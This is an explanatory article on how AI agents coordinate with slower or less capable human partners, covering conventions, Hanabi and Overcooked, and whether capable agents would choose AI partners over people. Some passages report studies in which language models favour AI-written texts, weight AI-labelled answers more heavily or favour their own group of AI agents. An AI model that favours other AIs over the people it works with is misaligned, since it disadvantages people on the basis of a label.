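# Legible conventions for cooperating with slower, less capable human partners

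## What a convention is, and how a partner can be slower or weaker

Human–AI coordination is the study of how an artificial agent and a person carry out a task together when the result depends on what both do. It draws on game theory, robotics and multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error from a score. Much of the difficulty arises because a joint task usually has more than one good solution. For example, two people carrying a table through a door must agree on who walks backwards, and either choice works. An agent that has practised at length with copies of itself has already made many such choices. A person who joins it does not know what it chose, and often reacts more slowly, sees less of the scene and has practised far less.

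### Lewis's account

Most later work on shared habits starts from the philosopher David Lewis's analysis in *Convention* (1969), which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as arguably still the received view in philosophy. One of Lewis's examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where for about a decade the telephone system cut off every local call after three minutes, without warning. Both parties wanted to be reconnected, which required one to call while the other waited. Residents got into the habit of having the original caller call back. They could instead have left it to the person who had been called, the older of the two, or the one whose name came first in the alphabet. Lewis grants that these rules would have been slightly less convenient, since the original caller may still remember the number, but any of them would have worked if enough people had followed it.

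The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his full definition. A regularity in the behaviour of some population, in a situation that keeps recurring, is a convention when

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform;
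- there is another regularity, incompatible with the first, to which everyone would prefer general conformity if at least all but one conformed to that one.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The clause about an alternative makes a convention arbitrary. Driving on the right is a convention because everyone could drive on the left instead, but eating is not a convention, even though everybody does it.

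Critics have challenged nearly every part of this definition, and two of their objections are relevant to machines. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore object to the requirement of common knowledge. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, and imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. A trained agent is a more extreme case, since it may follow a regular practice without representing anything else it could have learned. Work in machine learning therefore keeps Lewis's pattern of payoffs but omits his conditions about beliefs.

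### The same idea in scores

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything an agent has observed and done so far. At each step the team receives a numerical reward. In the games that matter here, both partners receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The return is the team's expected total reward over a whole game, often with later rewards counted a little less. J(π, π′) is the return when one partner follows policy π and the other follows π′. In self-play, both partners follow the same policy, so the return is J(π, π).

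Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, who built a training method for adaptable partners on this notion, define a convention as a set of policies. Any two policies inside the set must satisfy

J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε,

where ε is a small number. In words, the pair does nearly as well as the weaker of the two does with its own copy. Two sets count as different conventions when every mixed pair satisfies

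J(π, π′) ≤ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − δ,

with δ larger than ε. Mixing them costs at least δ.

A small matching game shows both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two friends who want to meet for dinner at one of two restaurants, Luigi's or Fabio's, and do not care which. They score 1 if they meet and 0 if they miss each other. Suppose they play for ten evenings and cannot talk beforehand. Always going to Luigi's and always going to Fabio's are equally good conventions, since either policy scores 10 when paired with a copy of itself. If one friend follows each policy, they score 0.

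A forgetful diner always chooses Luigi's but stays at home one evening in ten, at random. This diner scores 9 on average with a reliable Luigi's-goer and 8.1 with a forgetful copy, because either of them may fail to turn up. Since 9 is more than 8.1, the forgetful diner belongs to the Luigi's convention by the definition. Comparing against the weaker partner's score with a copy of itself separates points lost because a partner is unreliable from points lost because the partners follow different rules. A person's skill therefore doesn't determine whether they share the agent's convention.

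One more policy completes the picture. A follower starts at Luigi's and afterwards goes wherever the partner was the evening before. These are the scores over ten evenings:

| | Always Luigi's | Always Fabio's | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Luigi's | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always Fabio's | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Follower | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Researchers evaluate trained agents with this kind of grid. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the self-play score as the average of the diagonal and the cross-play score, for partners that trained separately, as the average of all the other entries. In this grid, the scores are 10 and 6.3. The difference measures how much a group of policies depends on habits that outsiders do not share.

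A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner or set of partners. Against a partner who is equally likely to be a Luigi's-goer or a Fabio's-goer, a fixed choice averages 5 and the follower averages 9.5, the most any policy can get. The follower falls half a point short of 10 because it has to find out who the partner is. Sriraman and colleagues also use coordination efficiency, which is the team's return divided by the best return possible with that partner. The follower reaches 90 per cent with the Fabio's-goer. A reliable Luigi's-goer reaches 100 per cent with the forgetful diner, although the pair scores only 9.

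The follower also shows a weakness in the definition. It works well with both fixed policies, which do not work with each other, so it fits neither convention exclusively. Sriraman and colleagues warn that trained populations can show complicated patterns of compatibility like this one. Adaptation can also fail when both partners adapt. If one follower starts at Luigi's and another at Fabio's, each goes the next evening to where the other has just been, and they miss each other all ten times. Partners therefore also have to coordinate on who adapts to whom.

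### Meeting a partner for the first time

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well with a new partner without having practised together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they pick the same one. They can only guess, so they expect to earn 0.1. If one lever's payoff is reduced to 0.9, they can earn 0.9 by both choosing it, whereas aiming for one of the other nine would earn them about 0.11 on average, because they still can't agree on which. Training by self-play would never settle on the 0.9 lever, since a policy that practises with its own copy can always match itself on a lever worth a full point. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) points out that in road traffic, robots from separate self-play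 runs would each learn at random to swerve left or right, and would crash half the time when they met.

Hu and colleagues imagined separate designers who agree beforehand on a training method but not on its results, which is a stricter setting than a first meeting with an arbitrary partner. People have not been trained by any such method, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) classes play with humans as ad-hoc teamplay, in which the partner may have learned in any way. This limits what a good cross-play score can show about play with humans. Wolski and colleagues varied the programming details of one well-known training method and found almost no change in how well the resulting agents worked together (4.85 against 4.89 points, in a single game). That result is reassuring about tests between programs, but it doesn't show how well the same agents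 would work with a person.

### Hanabi and Overcooked

Much of the evidence comes from two games. One is Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players that Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build a stack from 1 to 5 in every colour, scoring one point per card, for a maximum of 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in one partner's hand that match it. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and discarding a card or completing a stack recovers one. A third failed play ends the game with a score of zero.

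According to Bard and colleagues, a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify all 25 cards it needs, so players have to read more into a hint than its literal content. If a partner points out a single red card early on, when another hint looked more valuable, the holder can infer that the card is ready to play. Conventions grow out of inferences like this one, and programs have become very good at developing them with copies of themselves. Dizdarević and colleagues cite an average of 24.61 points for one self-play method, but that score does not carry over to new teammates.

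Overcooked is a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. Two cooks move about a small grid, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the counter for 20 points. In the experiments, they repeat this as often as they can in 400 steps. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen. The game is hard because they have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way. One layout is so cramped that the cooks collide, and another separates them so that neither can finish a soup alone.

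*OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that trained agents can get stuck even in the simplest kitchen when a person leaves plates on several counters. The agents stand in a corner or pick up and put down the same onion. More recently, in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, beat every existing zero-shot method in the comparison on Overcooked V2, the newer version of the game, although it knew little about that benchmark beforehand.

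### Six kinds of gap

In a contest, an opponent's weakness helps you. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a small decision tree in which a program plans for 3 points but gets 7 because its opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, the program heads for a branch worth 8 to both players, but its partner takes the wrong turn and they get 1, the worst possible result. A capable agent that plans for an equally capable partner can therefore do worse than one that aims for a lower score. But "less capable" covers at least six different things, and you can't tell from a low score which one caused it.

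Reaction time is the easiest limit to quantify. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, built simulated human partners for a lunar-landing game in which one player fires the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They took average delays from older measurements of people: 80 to 110 milliseconds for perceiving and deciding, and 60 to 80 for the movement itself. After acting, the simulated partner needs another 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can start something new. The game advances every 20 milliseconds, so seven to ten frames pass before a response takes effect. To help such a partner, the agent has to commit early, hold its course and never depend on a correction that a human cannot make in time.

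Extra time does little for someone who cannot see the signal. Simmons and colleagues assume that people notice a change in speed only once it reaches 7 to 11 per cent, and a change in angle only at 4.5 to 8 per cent. People also look in one direction at a time. The planner in *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025) therefore records where the person last saw each object and keeps that position on record while the object is out of view. A cook facing the stove, for example, may still believe that there is a clean plate on the counter behind them. The agent can make its signals larger, place them in view, and plan around what the partner believes as well as what is true.

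Memory limits how many conventions a person can hold at once. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) gives the familiar estimate of about seven chunks in short-term memory, with around eight seconds to move one chunk into long-term storage. Bard and colleagues say that a complete guide to every situation in Hanabi would be impractical to memorise even if somebody wrote one. An agent's best policy may amount to such a guide, but a human partner needs a few general rules, or reminders at the moment of use.

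Planning depth is the number of steps of reasoning a person carries out, either about future moves or about what the partner is thinking. Lewis doubted that people often hold expectations about expectations beyond the fourth order, and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) cites experiments that typically find one to three steps. A Hanabi move called the finesse shows why an extra step can matter. Ann tells Carl that he holds a 2. It is the red 2, which nobody can play yet because the red 1 has not been played, but Carl will take the hint as an invitation to play it. Bob, who plays between them and can see Carl's card, must ask why Ann would invite a mistake, conclude that his own newest card is the red 1, and play it first. One hint then gets two cards played, but only if Bob completes every step. With a partner who stops a step short, the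 agent should choose signals that need less inference. Alternatively, somebody can teach the finesse as a rule, which replaces the reasoning with something more to remember. The boundaries between these gaps are not sharp, and Fukushima and Puphal found that depth of reasoning alone does not explain the differences between human and machine conventions in Hanabi.

A partner may also be less skilled at the task itself. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, observe that chess players often copy a move from an engine and then cannot follow it up, because the move was best for a player who would find the next ten. In "hand and brain" chess, a team game, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses the move. When the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura plays it with a weaker partner, he often picks what he knows to be second best. An agent with a weaker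 partner likewise has to aim for a position its partner can handle rather than the strongest one.

The last gap is in practice time, which depends more on the circumstances than on the person. An agent can practise for as long as its designers pay for the computing, while a human partner may have a dozen rounds, or none. Still, people can use some conventions without practice. Bard and colleagues note that beginners at Hanabi start signalling playable cards in their first game, and confidently play cards that a hint has only partly identified. When practice is short, an agent does best to use conventions that the person already knows or can learn in a few rounds, even if cleverer ones exist.

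The forgetful diner example raises two questions. The first is how an agent can secure 9 points, the best score anyone can get with that partner. This requires behaviour that a limited partner can read. It must be legible, so that an observer can work out the goal early, and often predictable too, so that someone who knows the goal sees what they expected. The second question is whether an agent that can choose its partners has a reason to pass over the slower or weaker one, since a reliable copy would have earned 10.

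## Whether a gap in ability draws capable agents to partners like themselves

The argument that capable agents will avoid weaker partners is that an agent acts to raise its expected return, and this return rises with its partner's ability. An agent that can choose its partner will therefore take the most capable one available. By this reasoning, an agent that reliably goes to Luigi's in the restaurant game would pick a copy of itself over the forgetful diner.

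An agent that reasons this way wants the best partner, regardless of similarity, and would leave its own copy for a better one. Competition can still pair similar agents. If everyone wants the best partner, the best agents can pair with each other, the next best have to settle for each other, and the population sorts itself by ability.

The weakest premise is that the joint return rises with the partner's ability. An agent that always goes to Luigi's earns nothing with a partner who goes to Fabio's every evening, even though that partner is more reliable than the forgetful diner. The choice of partner also depends on how designers score the agent. If they use coordination efficiency, which allows for a partner's limits, the agent would lose nothing by staying with the forgetful diner.

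"Shared reward" is ambiguous too. Two partners may share their own pair's score, or all the agents in an organisation may share the total of all the pairs' scores. In the first case, an agent benefits from a partner who would raise its own pair's score. In the second, it benefits from whichever way of pairing all the agents would raise the total, and that can mean the opposite choice of partner.

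### Four agents, two abilities

If a pair's output is the product of its members' abilities, two agents of ability 10 and two of ability 1 produce a total of 101 when paired with their equals (100 + 1), but only 20 in mixed pairs (10 + 10). Multiplying abilities suits work in which one partner's failures spoil what the other does. Hanabi is partly like this, since a third failed play reduces the team's score to zero.

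Now suppose that a pair's output equals the ability of its better member. Pairing like with like gives 10 and 1, a total of 11, while two mixed pairs give 10 each, a total of 20. This assumption fits work that either partner could finish alone, such as finding the bug in a program, where putting both strong agents on the same bug wastes one of them.

The economist Gary Becker gave the general rule in a 1973 paper on marriage. Pairing agents of similar ability produces the larger total output when a strong partner adds more to a strong agent's output than to a weak agent's, and mixed pairs produce more when the reverse is true. The last two columns of the table show the comparison, with two further cases for contrast.

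| Output of a pair | Total, like with like | Total, mixed pairs | What a strong partner adds for ability 10 | What a strong partner adds for ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two abilities | 101 | 20 | 90 | 9 |
| Sum of the two abilities | 22 | 22 | 9 | 9 |
| Better member's ability | 11 | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| Better member's ability plus a tenth of the other's | 12.1 | 20.2 | 0.9 | 9 |

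Becker's rule also predicts which pairs will form, provided that partners can divide their output however they like. When output is the product of the two members' abilities, a strong agent can get at most 10 points in a mixed pair, while two strong agents can take 50 each, so mixed pairs break up. When output is the better member's ability, two strong agents get 5 points each and two weak agents get half a point each. A mixed pair makes 10 points, so both members do better together under any split that gives the strong agent between 5 and 9.5 points, such as 7 for the strong agent and 3 for the weak one.

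In the games described so far, partners can't make such offers, because each receives the pair's full score. In the bottom row of the table, a strong agent scores 11 with another strong agent and 10.1 with a weak one, so the two strong agents choose each other. Compared with mixed pairs, each strong agent gains 0.9, each weak agent loses 9, and the total of the two pairs' scores falls from 20.2 to 12.1. Bargaining over how to split the score would prevent this, because a weak agent could offer a strong one 6 of their 10.1 points, which is more than the 5.5 the strong agent would get from half of 11. Without bargaining, a designer who wants the larger total has to reward agents for the total or assign the partners.

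Economists call payoffs non-transferable when partners cannot divide them between themselves. Kuvalekar (2026), in *Skill Premia and Pre-Marital Investments in Marriage Markets*, studies a marriage market with such payoffs, in which everybody prefers a highly skilled partner. Highly skilled people then never seek out less skilled ones, but they may accept them, because finding a better match takes time. Such a match can do well partly because the partners can specialise. If one concentrates on paid work and the other on the household, a second high earner adds less than the first did. Human–AI teams can divide work in a similar way, with a program doing the calculations and a person finding out what the customer wants. A single number for ability hides this, because a person who would score very low on the program's part of the job may be the only one who can do the other part.

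Whether a gap in ability leads capable agents to favor partners like themselves depends on the task. In the Overcooked layout that separates the cooks, a slow cook holds up a fast one. In a task the agent could do unaided, a weaker partner does it little harm unless the partner gets in the way.

### Points per task and points per hour

The table treats every joint task as equally long, but people are slower than agents. Practitioners interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) estimated that an agent that takes five minutes over a task is still more than ten times faster than a colleague would be. The estimate concerns handing over a whole task rather than sharing one, but it gives a sense of how far apart the two partners in the next example might be.

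Suppose that an agent can work on a task with a person, which takes an hour and yields 10 points, or with another AI, which takes five minutes and yields 4. The human pairing yields two and a half times as many points per task, but only 10 points per hour, compared with 48 for the AI pairing. If the agent has an endless supply of tasks and must wait while the person works, the human pairing would have to yield more than 48 points per task to be worth choosing.

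Both of those conditions matter. An agent with only one task to do that day should work with the person, since 10 is more than 4 and the time saved has no other use. An agent that doesn't have to wait should also include the person. If the shared task needs the agent for only five of the sixty minutes, the agent can finish one task with the person and eleven with the AI in an hour, for 10 + 44 = 54 points, compared with 48 from working with the AI alone. Although the person is no faster, working with them is now worthwhile if it yields more than 4 points, the value of the one AI task it displaces, instead of more than 48.

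The time argument is therefore much stronger in some settings than in others. An agent landing a spacecraft with a human co-pilot can't do something else while the co-pilot reacts, but an office agent can usually work on other tasks while it waits for a person. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes deployed agents that collect requests and process them hourly or overnight, and others whose work can wait for human review. Builders of voice assistants, however, named delay as their biggest problem, because their systems have to keep up with a conversation.

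Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, present a mathematical model of several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information. In each period it can search existing records, work on parts of the task that don't need that information, or send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model penalizes delays, searches, interruptions and answers. In the model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the answer may arrive while it works.

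However, the agents' questions compete for the same person's time. The three researchers prove that no rule that looks at each task separately is always optimal. Their own rule estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. Over 864 simulated cases, its average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the best possible, and it cut costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, so it covers a slow partner but not a less skilled one.

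It also shows why a slow partner can be indispensable. Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer at all, and α the probability that one search finds an answer that is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30 per cent chance of success, the second 21 per cent and the third 14 per cent. Each failure makes it more likely that only the person knows, so waiting for them eventually becomes the better choice. If p is 0, as with a preference that nobody has written down, searching is useless from the start. Authority has the same effect. When only a manager can approve a purchase, a faster partner cannot help with that step, however many points per hour it earns.

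### The cost of learning a new partner's habits

An agent that changes partners also loses points while it learns the new partner's habits. If the present partner yields *a* points per round, a new one would yield *b*, and the agent loses *L* points in total while learning, then switching is better over *n* rounds only if *n*(*b* − *a*) > *L*. Suppose an agent already shares the Luigi's habit with the forgetful diner and earns 0.9 points an evening. With a reliable diner who goes to Fabio's, it would miss the meeting on the first evening and then earn a full point each time. Both choices yield 9 points over ten evenings, so the more capable stranger is the better choice only if they will meet on more than ten evenings.

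The inequality favours familiar partners, whether they are people or programs. An agent that has worked with the same person for a year may have good reason to stay with them when a more capable program becomes available. But a newly deployed agent has already adapted to its training partners, so it can work with a copy straight away, while it would first have to learn to work with a person. It could therefore gain less from working with a person who is just as able as the copy. The private conventions that agents develop when they train together can thus separate them from people even without a gap in ability.

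Language models do not necessarily pick up a person's habits as they work together. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs described the same images to each other over repeated rounds. When a person was paired with a model, the person often proposed a short convention that the model did not adopt. L is hard to offset for such a pair, because the shared habit that would offset it never forms.

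### When keeping to one's own kind pays

In the cases so far, similar partners ended up together as a by-product of ability, time or habit. Economic theory also describes conditions in which a preference for one's own kind succeeds by itself. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) models a large population whose members choose partners and then play a two-player game. Each member has a preference type, which determines what it tries to achieve, and the types that earn the highest material payoffs spread. A set of pairings is stable if every pair follows an agreement that neither member wants to break, and no two members could both do better by leaving their partners for each other.

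Two obvious types of agent can fail: those who are selfish and those who care only about the pair's total. Take a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 points if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and more than 3 to a player who betrays a cooperator. Two selfish partners will both defect and get 1 point each. Agents who care only about the total would cooperate, but they don't mind who gets what, so a selfish partner may take the larger share every time in a game whose best outcome gives one player 5 points and the other 1.

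The type that does best in the model is parochial. Its members value only partnerships with their own type, and within those they maximise the joint payoff. Two of them would earn 3 each in the dilemma, and neither has any reason to stay with an outsider who exploits it. Wang and Wu also identify a type that puts the pair's total first and its own payoff second, which prospers too if everyone's type is visible. If types are hidden, a member of this second type that leaves a bad partnership risks ending up with a worse partner, so it may stay. A parochial member doesn't face this problem because it places no value on a partnership with an outsider. Parochial members therefore still earn at least as much, on average, as any competing type.

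Wang and Wu contrast this with the view in biology, going back to W. D. Hamilton's 1964 papers, that altruism can survive if altruists tend to interact with one another, for instance because they are relatives. Under free partner choice, members of a competing type can also choose one another, and they may then outcompete altruists who play inefficiently.

All members of this population play the same game with the same possible actions, so the separation does not require a gap in ability. Whether the result carries over to AI agents depends on how people select them. It would be relevant if developers let agents choose partners freely, kept those with the highest payoffs for themselves, and passed those agents' preferences on to the next generation. Developers who assign partners, or who score agents on how well they work with people, would create a different selection pressure. Wang and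 Wu's result also covers only which arrangements are stable, not how a population would reach them.

### What language models choose

Three different findings can look like a preference for AI partners. First, an agent may earn less reward with a weaker partner, which is what tests with slow simulated partners measure. If the agent had no alternative partner, such a test doesn't show which partner it would choose. Second, an agent may avoid the weaker partner when it has an alternative. Third, it may treat a partner differently because that partner is labeled "human", regardless of ability. To detect this, experimenters have to change the label while keeping the partner's performance the same.

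The argument at the start of this section assumes that agents choose by expected return, and language models often don't. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions themselves or consult an expert. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point, but a model that consulted the expert lost points for the fee and the wait. At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, even a correct answer from the expert left a model with −0.5 or less, whereas a wrong answer of its own scored 0. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8 to 94.1 per cent of trials.

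The models also paid little attention to the expert's ability. When consultation was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60 to 95 per cent should have increased consultation by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4.3 to +5.6. The prompts didn't present the expert as a human, and You and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning mode. Still, models that behave like this would not reliably drop a slow partner for a fast one. Training can change this behaviour. When You and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models, those models lost 59 to 87 per cent fewer points through poor decisions on new questions. The argument therefore describes agents more accurately as they get better at maximising their return.

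Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) report the most direct test of choice between a human and a machine in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In mid-2024 they asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as estimating air traffic and recommending music. The models had no information about how well either had performed. Every model gave the human expert a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points.

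In a second experiment, each prompt showed the same models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One had been right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The model then had to bet 100 dollars on one of them for the next case. Bo and colleagues used six tasks, such as predicting heart disease or reoffending, and ran each 100 times with the human as the better predictor and 100 times with the algorithm. A model that followed the record would have bet on each equally often. When the task was predicting students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9 per cent of the time. The preference was weakest for heart disease, but they still chose the algorithm in 52.8 per cent of cases and the human in 34.6 per cent.

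In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stated preference for human experts was gone. Average ratings of the human and the algorithm were close to equal, and all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. Their bets were also much better than those of the earlier models. The percentages below, calculated from the paper's regressions, show how often a model would bet on the better predictor in a typical task.

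| | Human is the better predictor | Algorithm is the better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, January 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The algorithm's remaining advantage in 2026 is small and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). So the most striking result, that models bet on an algorithm even when it does worse, applies mainly to models from 2024.

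The 2024 bets show a bias tied to the label. When Bo and colleagues called both predictors algorithms, the models as a group showed no consistent preference. A capability gap can't explain why a model would bet on the less accurate predictor. It also isn't clear that the models favoured their own kind. In a variation on the ratings experiment, they trusted an "LLM agent" less than a plain "algorithm", although a language model is more like an LLM agent. The bet was also a single decision about whose forecast to use, so the model never had to work with the expert or wait for them.

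Other experiments have changed the label without letting models choose a partner. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models the unanimous wrong answers of seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3 per cent of cases when the participants were unlabelled, 17.4 per cent when they were labelled as AI assistants and 11.8 per cent when they were labelled as human. Only the rise for AI assistants was statistically significant, so the models gave extra weight to other AIs but did not clearly discount people. That extra weight largely disappeared when Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering.

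In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), agents divided points between members of two arbitrary groups. They favoured their own group when both groups consisted of AI agents, but this favouritism disappeared when they learned that the other group was entirely human. Identifying people as human can therefore protect them from this bias, at least when agents divide points.

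*AI–AI bias*, by Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), is often cited for the claim that AI prefers AI. They gave language models two texts about the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to choose. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. When GPT-4 wrote the model's text, models chose it for 89 per cent of products, 78 per cent of papers and 70 per cent of films. Human research assistants chose it for 36, 61 and 58 per cent. The human sample was small, with 13 assistants in total and six for each set of items. The differences were smaller with texts by the older GPT-3.5, and there was none for films.

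Laurito and colleagues measured a preference for a style of writing, not a choice of partner. The models weren't told who had written each text, and they weren't going to work with either author. Both texts described the same item, so neither choice could lead to a better joint result. The preference could still affect who works with whom if agents choose partners by reading their applications or bids, because a person who writes without AI help might lose out before anyone has looked at their work.

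Language models don't always prefer partners like themselves. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 choose one of six AI partners for a task. They told it that all six were equal in capability, speed and cost, and differed only in personality. When the model had no assigned personality, it matched partners to tasks, for example choosing the "open" partner every time for creative work. When the researchers assigned it one of the partners' personalities, it chose a partner with the same personality less often than chance would predict.

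People sort partners by label too. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI", but all of them were people, so the labels did not reflect any difference in ability. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18 per cent less than players labelled human. They took part in 83.5 per cent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 per cent for players labelled human, and got worse terms in the deals they did join. If people and AI agents end up working apart, people's choices may be part of the reason.

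No published experiment appears to have an agent choose repeatedly between a slow human partner and a fast AI one. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) similarly notes that little work gives a decision-maker both AI and non-AI helpers in the same sequential task. A test of the argument would let the agent work with each partner long enough to learn what the pair could earn. It would vary the partners' speed and skill separately, and in some rounds it would give the agent other work to do while it waited. It would also swap the "human" and "AI" labels, because an agent that changed partners after the swap would be choosing by label rather than by performance.

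## How agents trained together come to rely on private conventions

A newly trained agent can work with a copy of itself straight away, because the two share habits that nobody designed and no outsider knows. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes a small game that shows how such a habit forms. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light bulb on or leave it off, and Bob sees the bulb. She can also give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet himself, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and gain half a point.

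At first both players act almost, but not exactly, at random. Suppose Bob guesses "dog" 52 per cent of the time when the bulb is on and 48 per cent when it is off. When Alice sees a dog, switching the bulb on then earns 0.4 points on average (0.52 × 10 − 0.48 × 10), and leaving it off loses 0.4. The learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring action slightly more likely. If Alice comes to light the bulb for 55 per cent of dogs and 45 per cent of cats, a lit bulb means a dog 55 per cent of the time. Guessing "dog" when the bulb is lit then earns Bob 1 point on average, so the algorithm strengthens that guess, which in turn makes Alice's signal earn more. The early gains are smaller than those from the safe options, so the code forms only if the players keep trying the bulb. Once complete, it earns 10 points a game. A player who abandoned it alone would lose 10 points each game instead of gaining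 10, so further training keeps it in place.

If Bob's initial preference had gone the other way, the same steps would have produced the opposite code. When Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs separately and swapped the partners, about half of the new pairings scored 10 and the rest −10. The average was roughly zero, less than Alice could have scored by ending the game. No outsider took part in training, so the score didn't favour a code that an outsider could follow.

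Larger games allow many more such codes. In Hanabi tests from 2020, Hu and colleagues found a self-play agent that hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. An agent from another training run took the same hint to mean that it should play the second card. Agents of this type averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs.

### Shuffling the labels

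The same process occurs in the lever game, which has nine levers worth 1 point and one worth 0.9, even though strangers have a good choice there. If each copy pulls a lever with probability *p*, pulling that lever earns its value times *p* on average. At the start every *p* is about 0.1, so a 1-point lever earns about 0.1 and the 0.9-point lever about 0.09. Whichever 1-point lever happens to have a slightly higher probability earns the most, so its probability rises until both copies always pull it. Training can settle on any of the nine, so agents from separate runs rarely match, although both could have chosen the only lever worth 0.9.

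Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes an agent practise with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. Self-play maximises J(π, π), the return of a policy with its own copy. Other-Play maximises

J_OP(π) = the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all φ in Φ,

where Φ is the set of the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a way of relabelling actions, observations and situations that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, and φ(π) is the partner's policy after relabelling. In the lever game, any reordering of the nine full-point levers is a symmetry. An agent that always pulls lever 3 meets a copy whose lever 3 may now be any of the nine, so it earns one ninth of a point. No relabelling can move the odd lever, so pulling it always earns 0.9. Other-Play agents duly settled on it, and did as well with strangers as with their training partners.

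In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them separately for each player before every training game, a method called Other-Play. This raised the average score with partners from other training runs from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents also had to predict whether their own cards were playable, the average was 17.65 without shuffling and 22.07 with it. In a small trial, 20 members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

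Shuffling the colours rules out codes that give the fifth colour a special meaning, but it still allows codes that treat all colours alike. One Other-Play agent, for example, used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries before training starts, which is easy to write for a deck of cards but hard for an office. It also assumes that an unfamiliar partner has gone through the same training. An agent that pulled the 0.9 lever would score nothing with ordinary self-play agents, because none of them pulls it.

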